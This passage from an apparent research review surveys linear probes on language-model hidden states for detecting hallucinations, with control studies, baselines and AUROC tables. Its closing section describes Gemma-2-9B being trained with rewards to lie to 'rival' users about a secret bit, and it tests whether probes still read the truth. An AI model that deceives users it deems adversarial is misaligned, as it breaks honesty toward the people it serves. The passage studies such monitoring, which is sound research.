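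Properties other than truth can also meet these conditions. For example, exactly one of two contradictory statements about how much of the brain people use matches popular belief, so the search could just as well find a probe for popularity, and the method can't distinguish it from a probe for truth. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) measured an average AUROC of 0.54 for the method on three datasets, compared with 0.95 for logistic regression with labels.

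According to Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on labelled hidden states to detect when a model "agrees" with a false statement. Shelmanov and colleagues criticise training on statements supplied to the model, because the resulting detector may do worse on text that the model writes itself.

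Two studies from 2024 influenced later work. The first tested the semantic entropy probes described earlier, which can be trained without checking whether answers are correct. The probes performed slightly worse than the sampling they were meant to replace. In the second, Orgad and colleagues found that signs of an error are concentrated in a few tokens, so a probe that reads other tokens can miss them.

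### Invented details in long answers

Most early studies used questions with one short answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token of a long answer as the model wrote it. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because their start and end in the text are clear.

To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet find the entities in each answer and search the web for evidence. They counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude found that the evidence did not support it, or found too little evidence to decide.

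An entity can span several tokens, only one of which is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the final digits. Training therefore began by requiring the probe to score every token correctly, then gradually shifted to counting only the highest score within each entity. The probe could then flag an invented date by reacting to a single token.

Their main results, as AUROCs, were:

| Method | Long answers, Llama 8B | Long answers, Llama 70B | Trivia, Llama 8B | Trivia, Llama 70B |
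|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The linear probe had a large advantage on long answers. On trivia, the advantage depended on the model, and plain token entropy did better than the probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The adapters in the last row, which are small trainable additions to the language model, improved detection but also altered the hidden states, so only the linear probe's results are evidence about what the original hidden states contained.

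Even the probes with better results miss many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter model caught 65% of the hallucinated ones.

The labels were also imperfect. A human annotator's labels matched Claude's for 84% of a sample of 50 entities. When the researchers inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude flagged 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Counting "too little evidence" as hallucination could also mislabel real but obscure people, since there may be little about them on the web. A probe that only detected obscure names could then appear to detect some falsehoods, and the test set wouldn't reveal this because it used the same kind of labels.

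*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) also tested probes on long answers, using open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes performed about as well as methods that compare many samples, with up to 100 times less computation. Success at this scale makes it less likely that the correlation exists only in small models.

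Both groups also found that a probe on one model's hidden states could detect errors in text written by another model. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, which used the probes with adapters, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probed model had written the text itself. This is useful for monitoring a model whose hidden states are unavailable. But it also suggests that much of what these probes detect is not the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, since the probed model has no access to that model's hidden states.

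### Whether hidden states are the best source

Shelmanov and colleagues compared hidden states with other values inside a language model. They built "uncertainty heads", small transformers with about 10 million parameters that read the model's internal values and score each claim in its answer. They trained the heads on biographies, using GPT-4o to split each answer into claims and label them.

The performance measure was PR-AUC, which summarises what fraction of flagged claims are really unsupported as the detector flags more claims. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common errors are. On biographies written by Mistral 7B, a random detector would score 0.29. The best method based on token probabilities alone scored 0.50, Azaria and Mitchell's method scored 0.54, and the uncertainty head scored 0.66.

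The uncertainty head in this comparison used the attention weights from each token to the few tokens before it and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, but not hidden states. On a separate set of biographies, it scored 0.64, while a head that used only hidden states scored 0.58. Adding hidden states to the first head's inputs lowered its score to 0.59.

Extra information can't make the best possible detector worse, so the problem must lie in the training. The heads that used hidden states started to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those that used attention might not overfit even after ten. In MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), Shelmanov explains that a detector using hidden states tends to memorise which topics the model handles well. A probe could easily do this because hidden states contain a lot of information about the topic. The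 comparison used a flexible transformer as the detector, so a heavily penalised linear probe might overfit less.

### Right answers that a model doesn't give

A probe can also rank possible answers to the same question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used this to test whether models encode facts that they fail to state. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers:

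K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

Suppose an engraver was born in Ghent and the possible answers are "Ghent", "the city of Ghent", "Bruges", "Antwerp" and "Leuven". Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. If a method ranks "Ghent" above all three wrong answers but "the city of Ghent" above only two, K is 5/6, or 0.83.

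Gekhman and colleagues calculated K for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from a model and used a language model to judge which were right. They then compared a linear probe on the hidden states with scores that use only output probabilities, including P(True). The probe had a higher average K than any other score on all three models tested. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

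For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. When the probe instead chose among the answers the model did produce, accuracy was 12% higher in relative terms than with the model's usual answer.

K compares answers to the same question, so a probe can't get a high score just by recognising hard questions. However, the probe could have learned something about the answers other than whether the model "knows" them. For example, if a few large firms made most of the products in the questions, a probe could do well by scoring large firms higher. The 9% figure needs particular caution because the right answers came from a dataset, and their wording may have differed from the model's own.

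*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar gap. The researchers trained two probes on the model's hidden states, one to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was consistently somewhat more accurate than the model, and the second was often more than 90% accurate. But the probe for the correct option had learned from each test's answer key, an advantage the model didn't have, so its higher accuracy doesn't prove that the model already had the answer.

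### Predictions before the answer starts

Gekhman and colleagues' probe needs a proposed answer. The probes in *No Answer Needed* use only the question, and on TriviaQA they predicted whether a model would answer correctly with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83. The confidence scores that the models gave when asked had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.64.

Some models replied "I don't know" even though the instructions called for a specific answer. The researchers counted these replies as wrong, but the questions that prompted them had lower probe scores than questions the models answered incorrectly. Since both groups had the same label, the label can't explain this difference, which suggests that the probe's direction is related to whether the model attempts an answer.

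Some individual scores would make sense if the probe were measuring how familiar a name is, which usually but not always goes with knowing the person's birth year. When asked for people's birth years, Mistral 7B was right about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein but wrong about A. A. Milne, giving 1892 instead of 1882. All three people are famous, and all three questions had very high scores.

Cohen and colleagues also used probes to predict, before a model answered, whether its answer would be correct. They tested 16 sets of questions, which included science, mathematics and programming. The probes were only slightly more accurate for larger models, averaging 67% across the sets for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 68% for one with 3 billion and 69% for one with 8 billion.

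Lee and colleagues found a much clearer effect of size when they tested 25 models. AUROCs were 0.86 to 0.91 for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and close to 0.98 for the largest, with 70 billion. But the models were given answers instead of generating their own. A larger model stores more facts that can be compared with a supplied answer, while its own mistakes occur on questions where it lacks the relevant facts. That could explain why size helps much more with detecting errors in supplied answers than with detecting the model's own errors.

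### Predictions during a chain of reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives a probe more hidden states to read. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tested how early in this reasoning a probe could predict the outcome. David gave Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 1,500 mathematics problems, half of them easy and half hard, and trained probes on last-layer hidden states taken after different amounts of reasoning.

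After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84. The best combination of next-token entropy and length needed eight tokens to reach 0.59. Four tokens are too few to contain much reasoning, so the probe must have relied mainly on what the model had extracted from the problem.

Problem difficulty could explain much of that. Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a score that recorded only whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of about 0.77. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones. The probe was therefore detecting more than whether a problem was easy or hard, although difficulty also varies within each group.

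The probe improved a little with more reasoning. After 32 tokens, the AUROC was 0.84 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. David stopped every response at 512 tokens, so some solutions may have counted as wrong because they were cut off. In that case, the probe was partly predicting which solutions would be long.

### Whether one direction carries the signal

Many proposed detectors are more complex than a linear probe. For example, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues modelled how hidden states change from layer to layer, and report that this distinguished right from wrong answers better than existing methods. Lee and colleagues tested whether such complexity is necessary, using the hidden state at the last token in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets that supply both factual and hallucinated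 text.

They split each hidden state into its position along the difference of means and everything else. The average results were:

| What the probe could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means only | 0.834 |
| Everything except the difference of means | 0.499 |
| Everything, without a penalty on the weights | 0.928 |
| Everything, with a penalty on the weights | 0.952 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal is overwhelmingly a "mean shift", a difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. The fall to 0.499 does not support this conclusion, because it would happen whatever the data contained. When all the weights are zero, the slope of the logistic loss is proportional to the difference between the two averages. Removing that direction makes the averages equal, so the slope becomes zero. The loss has no other minimum, so the best weights are all zero and the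 probe gives every answer the same score.

The earlier example with two numbers shows how misleading this can be. The difference of means was (1, 0), so removing it leaves only the second number, which is 0, 2 or 4 for both right and wrong answers, and detection falls to chance. Yet the removed direction has an AUROC of only 0.67 by itself, compared with 1 for the two numbers together, because the second number is needed to correct the first.

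Something similar seems to happen in real hidden states. The difference of means accounts for about three-quarters of the full probe's advantage over guessing (0.334 out of 0.452). Lee and colleagues then used a method called linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the direction for variation that both groups share:

w = Σ⁻¹(mean of h (hallucinated) − mean of h (factual))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the hidden state vary together within each group. Adjusting for Σ, with a standard correction for limited data, raised the AUROC to 0.920. In the example, the same adjustment would turn (1, 0) into almost exactly (1, −1).

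Every linear probe reads a single direction, so it isn't surprising that one direction can contain most of the signal that linear probes find. But a non-linear network did no better, with an AUROC within 0.002 of logistic regression's in every combination of model and dataset. So for recognising supplied false answers, the choice of direction matters much more than the complexity of the probe.

The directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average overlap of about 0.12. Cohen and colleagues, who worked with models' own answers, found the same for most of their directions. A single universal direction therefore cannot explain all these results, though how far this limits a probe on new subjects is a separate question.

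The largest limitation appeared in Lee and colleagues' small test of Qwen2.5-7B's own answers to 817 questions. The direction that separated right from wrong answers when they were supplied to the model had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself, no better than guessing. A probe trained on the model's own answers might still have worked, as it did in other studies. But the single-direction result describes how models react to true and false text, and it may not describe their uncertainty about what they are going to say.

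### What a correlation establishes

These studies show that a simple probe can extract information about errors from hidden states, at least on questions like those it was trained on. The result holds across several model families, different kinds of answers and different research groups, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one experiment.

It is much less clear what the information is. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier that had no access to the models' hidden states. It was trained to predict which questions each language model would answer correctly, using only an embedding of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA, this text classifier beat the hidden-state probe for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the probe. A classifier can therefore score well on TriviaQA without any access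 to the model's own uncertainty. The hidden-state probes did better than the text classifier on several other sets of factual questions, which suggests that they also used information specific to the model.

These studies also cannot show that a model uses the information a probe detects, because the probe's AUROC would be the same whether or not any later layer used the probe's direction.

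## Control studies of what probes detect and which errors they miss

A probe can predict errors without detecting uncertainty. It might respond to hard questions or obscure names, or duplicate information already in the output probabilities. Control studies control for these simpler explanations and measure how much of the probe's performance remains. The remainder varies between models and kinds of error, and is often well below the original score.

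### Random labels

One control is to shuffle the labels among the hidden states before training. The probe then has no true relation between states and labels to learn, so any success on new data comes from chance or a flaw in the procedure. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) applied this control to probes that predict how badly the small model GPT-2 will do on each token of a text. After an adjustment for output confidence, the real probe's scores had a correlation of 0.292 with the model's loss. Ten probes trained on shuffled labels had an average correlation of 0.014, and none reached 0.292.

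Probes trained on shuffled labels don't always score at chance. When Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers, guessing would have been right 28% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels were right 33–42% of the time, and Kirin did not find out why. One probe trained on the real labels scored 40%, 12 points above guessing but only 6 above its shuffled counterpart. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.750 for a probe tested on areas of physics absent from its training data, but shuffled labels produced similar scores often enough (p = 0.37) that the result is weak evidence of a signal.

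Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising. In their version, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can memorise which label goes with which word. Shuffled labels can't be used for this because they follow no pattern. For error detection, a researcher might label each engraver "right" or "wrong" by coin toss and apply that label to every question about that person. A probe could then do well on new questions about the same engravers only by memorising who they are. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones. A probe with 80% accuracy on the real labels and 75% on the random ones might owe most of its success to memorised names.

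As Carmichael points out, a selective probe can still be redundant, because the model's output confidence may contain the same information.

### Removing output confidence

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing the effect of a third. Let p be a probe's score, l the model's loss and c its output confidence. If r stands for the ordinary correlation between two of them, then:

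partial correlation = (r_pl − r_pc × r_lc) / √((1 − r_pc²)(1 − r_lc²))

Suppose the probe's score correlates at 0.5 with the loss, and output confidence correlates at −0.6 with the score and −0.7 with the loss. The numerator is 0.5 − 0.42, or 0.08, and the denominator is 0.57, so the partial correlation is 0.14. Most of the original 0.5 came from information that the probe shares with output confidence. If the probe's score were uncorrelated with confidence, the partial correlation would be 0.70.

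With several controls, one regression predicts the score from the controls and another predicts the loss from them. The partial correlation is the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions. Carmichael used ranks instead of raw values, which keeps a few extreme losses from dominating the result.

The text came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each token, Carmichael recorded the loss, the length of the hidden state and the model's output confidence, measured as the probability of its top choice. The probe learned to predict whether the loss was higher than the confidence and length would suggest.

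For GPT-2, the controls reduced the correlation between the probe's score and the loss from 0.514 to 0.289. This 44% drop was the smallest among the 14 models. The average drop was 60.3%, and the largest was 76%.

The remaining 0.289 might have come from badly calibrated confidence. To check, Carmichael trained a small non-linear network to predict the loss from the same two controls and removed its predictions instead. The partial correlation was then 0.319, so miscalibration doesn't explain the result. Adding entropy to the original controls lowered the correlation from 0.289 to 0.211, which means the probe was partly detecting how the model had spread probability over tokens other than its top choice.

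The strictest test controlled for whatever a small network could learn about the loss from the last layer, which determines the output. The partial correlation for GPT-2 was then 0.140. This is weak, but it is direct evidence that middle layers can contain information about errors that is hard to recover from the output.

### Models that lose the signal

Carmichael claims more broadly that some models keep this information and others lose it. The best evidence comes from the Pythia models, which have the same training text and nearly the same training procedure but differ in size and shape, including the number of layers and attention heads. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up each attention step.

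| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Partial correlation | With last-layer information also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicate texts removed | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
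| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three models with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, and all the others score above 0.20. Probing other layers didn't raise the low scores, and non-linear probes raised them only slightly.

Training checkpoints show when the signal disappeared. Early on, the 1B and 1.4B models had partial correlations of 0.315 and 0.297. Both fell below 0.15 about a ninth of the way through training. The 1B model recovered and finished at 0.246, while the 1.4B model recovered only briefly and finished at 0.106. The 1.4B model was nevertheless better than the 1B model at predicting text by the end of training.

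Carmichael concludes that training erased the signal. A more benign explanation is that the 1.4B model learned to express in its output what the probe had previously found only in its hidden states. The probe would then have little to add, and the model would also predict text better. But this doesn't explain why the larger Pythia models, which usually predict text better still, kept the signal.

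The pattern could also be luck. Carmichael calculates that the chance of the two lowest scores falling on the pair with 24 layers and 16 heads is 1 in 28, because there are 28 ways to pick two of the eight sizes. But the 2.8B and 6.9B models also have the same number of layers and heads as each other, and low scores for that pair would have looked just as striking. Counting both pairs raises the chance to 2 in 28, or 7%. The second 1.4B model makes luck less likely. Even if the pattern is real, it can't show whether the layers or the heads are responsible, because no Pythia model has 24 layers with a different number of heads.

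Other families show equally large differences. At 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 scored 0.263 and Llama 3.2 scored 0.091. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 0.286, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.093. These models differ in training as well as shape. Shape can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B all have 32 layers, 32 heads and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, yet they scored 0.093, 0.313 and 0.240 respectively. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence supports. Carmichael's narrower claim is that shape decides the outcome within one training procedure, and that changing the procedure changes which shapes lose the signal.

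The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its largest model has 32 billion parameters. The finding that confidence accounts for much of a probe's score rests on 14 models and is fairly secure for this measure. Confirming the finding about shape would require training models that differ only in depth or only in the number of heads.

### Why Llama 3.1 8B passes other tests

Llama 3.1 8B nearly fails Carmichael's test, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe predicted its wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.80. The two results are compatible because the tests use different labels. The loss on a Wikipedia article is high when the model lacks a fact, but also when the writer chose an unusual word or began a sentence in an unexpected way, and many tokens state no fact. A probe could therefore detect missing facts perfectly and still correlate only weakly with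 the loss over a whole article. The article was also written by someone else, while the trivia probe predicted errors in the model's own answers.

The trivia result also reflects any information the probe shares with output confidence. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) largely avoids this problem by looking only at questions where all eight of a model's sampled answers agreed. The questions asked for numerical answers about companies' financial filings. Semantic entropy is zero for every such answer, so it can't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones.

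On FinQA, one of the two sets of questions, 15–23% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Linear probes detected these errors with AUROCs of 0.68–0.77, compared with 0.55–0.63 for the best output-based methods, which included token probabilities and the model's own true-or-false judgement of its answer. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the three models tested, so its hidden states contain information about wrong answers that common measures of output confidence miss, even though Carmichael found almost none about the loss on individual tokens.

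A probe with an AUROC of about 0.7 is useful but far from reliable. If 20% of the unanimous answers are wrong and the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUROC of 0.72, reviewing the fifth of answers with the worst scores would catch about 41% of the errors. Reviewing a random fifth would catch 20%.

Questions that get unanimous answers can still differ in difficulty. A model is more likely to err on a question that requires several calculations than on one that requires copying a figure from a table, and a probe could detect that difference from the question alone.

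### Difficulty and other cheap signals

Kirin's study shows how much of a probe's apparent advantage can depend on the baseline. The model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown, given a few facts and rules. On the first set of puzzles, the probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning clearly beat token confidence. But the model makes more mistakes on puzzles that need more proof steps, and token confidence at that stage is a poor indicator of the number of steps.

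Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new puzzles and added six facts about each one to the token-confidence baseline, such as the number of steps and the length of the prompt. Adding the hidden states improved the AUROC by 0.153 over token confidence alone, but by only 0.053 over token confidence and the six facts, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The width of this interval depended on an arbitrary detail, how the software broke ties when it split the puzzles into groups. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 repetitions with different tie-breaking.

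The baseline was stricter than a practical one because one of the six facts identified the correct option, which a developer wouldn't know for a new question.

Timing, but not difficulty, might explain the probe's success at ranking two answers to the same puzzle, because the wrong answer usually came sooner. Among 237 such pairs, the probe correctly ranked 76% of those in which the wrong answer came first, but only 52% of the rest. It may have been detecting that the model was about to answer too early. A separate language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so this information was largely visible in the text. On a set of school mathematics problems, the probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

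Where the probe reads also matters. In an older version of the test, the probe read everything before the line marked as the final answer. Kirin checked 1,557 of these responses and found that 56% already contained the correct conclusion before that line. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising a correct answer already in the text rather than predicting one.

Mishra and colleagues compared a probe with a wider range of alternatives that need little compute. They tried to predict whether an irrelevant detail changes a model's confidence. In one problem, a 2 kg object moves at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10 m², and the model has to calculate its kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, 36 J, for floor areas of 10, 20, 40 and 80 m². But the probability it assigned to that answer was 2.8 times lower with the largest floor than with the smallest.

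The researchers built 155 groups of four such problems and used algebra software to verify that the varying detail couldn't affect the answer. They called a group sensitive if the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Half of the 140 groups they labelled for Qwen were sensitive. Before the model answered, a linear probe predicted which groups these were.

| Predictor | AUROC |
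|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict correct answers | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Fitted entropy | 0.727 |
| Words in the problem | 0.651 |
| Text of the model's reasoning | 0.599 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.480 |

Fitted entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, passed through a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the groups and calculated both AUROCs on each sample. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than fitted entropy's, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. With only 135 groups, the probe could plausibly be somewhat worse than fitted entropy or considerably better. In the comparison with the words in the problem, the probe led by 0.11, which would have looked convincing if reported alone.

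This experiment did not test error detection, since a model can be sensitive and still answer correctly, as it did in the floor example. The general probe for correct answers predicted sensitivity about as well as the specialised probe, so the two may have detected much of the same information. Mishra and colleagues recommend judging any probe against a fitted measure of output uncertainty, which seems right because the probe learns from labelled examples, and a baseline without those labels is at a disadvantage.

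### Recall and truth

Even a probe that beats these baselines may detect something other than whether an answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. A model asked for the birthplace of someone it has learned nothing about may just produce a plausible city. If asked where Barack Obama was born, it might answer "Chicago" because so much text connects him with that city. Both answers are wrong, but the second uses a learned association, much as a right answer would.

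To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They blocked attention to the person's name and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much each model's prediction changed. This entropy-based measure can also quantify disagreement between two models.

Suppose there are only two possible answers. If blocking the name lowers the probability of the model's answer from 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If it lowers the probability from 50% to 40%, the divergence is only 0.007 bits, so the name had little effect on the answer.

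The researchers used the average divergence for right answers as the cut-off. They called errors with divergence above it associated hallucinations and the rest unassociated hallucinations. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. They tested how well different methods distinguished each kind of error from right answers, using equal numbers of each.

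| Method, for Llama 3 8B | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

In a separate test, agreement among five sampled answers had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.62. Every method did much worse on associated errors, and the answer's probability was no better than guessing.

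Page views contain no information about the model's internal state, yet unassociated errors made up 94% of Llama's responses about the least-viewed people, compared with 34% for the most-viewed. So a probe that only detected how well known a person is could come close to the best results for unassociated errors. But page views are useless for detecting associated errors, most of which concern well-known people. These errors made up 14% of responses about the most-viewed people and 1% of those about the least-viewed.

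The results might seem circular, because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by an internal property and then found that internal properties distinguish one group from right answers but not the other. They accept that differences in attention follow from the sorting, but answer the objection with two further experiments. When they corrupted the hidden states of the name or of the last token, predictions changed a lot for right answers and associated errors but much less for unassociated errors.

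The experiment on the name is not very independent of the sorting, because information from the name can reach the last token only through attention. If blocking that attention hardly changes the prediction, corrupting the name's hidden states shouldn't change it much either. The experiment on the last token is more independent. It shows where the computation takes place but doesn't test whether the hidden state also contains a signal of truth.

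The low AUROC for associated errors is harder to dismiss. If there were a separate signal of truth, it could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones after sorting by the effect of the name, and the probes had labelled examples to learn it from. The sorting might even have helped the probes, because all the associated errors have a divergence above the average for right answers, while the right answers fall on both sides of it. But 2,000 training examples are not many for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so a probe with more data might do better.

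The same difference appeared when the researchers trained the model to decline questions. After training on questions that had led to unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but after training on those that had led to associated errors, it declined only 33% of new ones. The study covers four kinds of fact about people and two fairly small models, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But it explains why a probe can do well on an obscure engraver's birthplace and much worse on a well-known person's.

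### Failures in long reasoning

Reasoning models can also fail in different ways that the single label "wrong" doesn't distinguish. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems into three kinds. To do this, they restarted the model from different points in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the right answer.

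The researchers call a solution unrecoverable from a step if the model's success rate is at most 10% there and at every later point they test. In a capability gap, the solution is unrecoverable from the beginning. In a single-step failure, it becomes unrecoverable partway through. In a near miss, it never becomes unrecoverable, and the model could still have reached the right answer by continuing differently from the last point tested. For example, a solution would be a single-step failure if the model succeeded in 6 of 8 attempts from the beginning, 0 of 8 after step 4, 3 of 8 after step 6, and 0 of 8 after step 8 and every later step tested. It would become unrecoverable at step 8 rather than step 4, because the model did better after step 6.

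Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3 models to predict whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked or reversed its work, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 lead the researchers had required in advance to conclude that it used information in the hidden states.

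For the larger model, the probe missed 81% of single-step failures and 47% of near misses, meaning that it gave them at least a 50% chance of being correct. It missed capability gaps about as often as single-step failures. So it tended to miss hopeless solutions more often than those the model could still have rescued. After the researchers controlled for four variables, including difficulty and length, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a single-step failure than a near miss. For the smaller model, the difference was only 3.7 points.

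These miss rates depend on the 50% cut-off and on how the researchers trained the probe. They trained a second probe on the same hidden states, but used the success rates of the restarted attempts as labels. The first probe gave a single-step failure a higher score than a near miss in 76% of comparisons, and the second did so in 40%. The hidden states therefore contain information that can reverse the order, but training on final answers didn't extract it. The two probes also differed in design, so the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

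Locating the step that ruined a solution was harder. These steps usually come about 70–75% of the way through, so the researchers compared the probes with a simple rule that guesses the step from the solution's length alone. A probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs on 2,289 single-step failures from the smaller model. An average of five probes beat it in only one of two versions of the experiment. The internal states may therefore contain some useful information, but the labels may be too noisy for a probe to show it, since each success rate came from only 8 to 16 attempts.

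### Errors that cheaper signals miss

A developer who already has token probabilities needs to know which additional errors a probe would catch. Carmichael measured this by letting a probe and output confidence each flag 20% of GPT-2's tokens. Of all the errors, 14.9% were caught by the probe but missed by confidence. A random detector flagging as many tokens would have added 13.0%, because it would also flag some of the errors that confidence missed. When Carmichael applied probes trained on Wikipedia text to three sets of questions, they usually caught 11–13% of errors that confidence missed. Those tests had no random detector for comparison, so the probes may have added very little.

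The evidence is stronger for probes trained directly on wrong answers. They score highest on errors about obscure subjects, but token probabilities and simple measures of a subject's fame also detect most of those errors. Probes have their clearest advantage on confident errors, such as Wang's unanimous wrong answers and some of the associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' study, although they detect these only moderately well. Their AUROC on these errors is typically 0.6 to 0.8, while output-based methods are close to guessing or only modestly better.

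Popular misconceptions are even harder to detect. Carmichael's test included TruthfulQA, a set of questions that prompt models to repeat common falsehoods. On fluent false answers to these questions, the probe's AUROCs for three models were 0.50, 0.57 and 0.56. The probe was trained on token loss rather than on wrong answers, so a different one might do better. But in these controls, the evidence of a usable signal is weakest for errors such as repeating the claim that people use only 10% of their brains.

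## Tests of probes on new subjects, wordings and tasks

A high score on held-out questions usually shows only that a probe works on questions like those it was trained on. Researchers typically create the held-out set by splitting one dataset at random, so its questions share the training questions' subjects, wording and answer format. They also share any accidental pattern that links these features to the labels, such as wrong answers being more often about obscure people. Questions from another source may not follow the same pattern.

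### Two targets with the same labels

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates this problem with a simple game. A language model's instructions state a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. A probe reads the hidden state just before the answer. There are four kinds of trial:

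| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On trials with allies, the secret bit always equals the answer the game calls for. Training a probe on only those trials to predict the secret bit is therefore the same calculation as training it to predict the answer, and gives the same w and b. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More ally trials or a better fitting method wouldn't make the two probes differ.

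Trials with rivals separate the two targets because their labels are opposite there. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ordered pair into a wrongly ordered one, so a probe's AUROCs for the secret bit and the called-for answer must add up to 1. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals on every trial. On these trials, last-layer probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit and 0.994 for the called-for answer. The low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or erased the truth, because probes trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 for the secret bit on the same hidden states.

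An aliased probe can also track the truth. In two training runs, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the secret bit. Probes trained on their ally trials predicted the bit on rival trials with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The training labels were as ambiguous as before, so only testing on rival trials could show how the probes would behave.

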